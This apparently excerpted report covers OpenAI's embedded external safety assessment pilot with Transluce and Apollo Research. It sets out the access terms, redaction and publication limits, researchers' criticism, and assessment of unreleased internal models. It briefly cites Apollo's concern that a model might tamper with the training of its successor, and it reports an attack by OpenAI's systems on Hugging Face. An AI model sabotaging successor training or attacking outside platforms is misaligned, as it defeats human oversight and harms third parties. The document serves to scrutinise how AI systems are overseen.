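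Transluce published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says that its staff will have six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted. Transluce isn't taking payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

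Without these rights to describe the conditions, a reader couldn't tell whether a report is short because the assessors found little or because OpenAI removed a lot. If OpenAI redacts the transcripts behind a finding, Apollo can tell readers that they are missing, but readers still have to trust Apollo's account of them.

#### Criticism of the programme

Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what assessors have missed. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an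 approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

Two months earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that evaluators need the same access as employees because testing only the finished model comes too late. A model might do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo cited an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face and traced it to a much earlier stage of development. The pilot covers training and internal use, so it meets part of this demand.

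### Models that have not been released

Apollo's concern about models in internal use is practical. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Anthropic has also described mathematical results from an unreleased research version of Claude. Such models don't appear in the delay tables because they have no release date to count from.

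For their outside assessments, Apollo can examine selected unreleased models, and Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing any results about that model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive those results in the complete, unredacted report.
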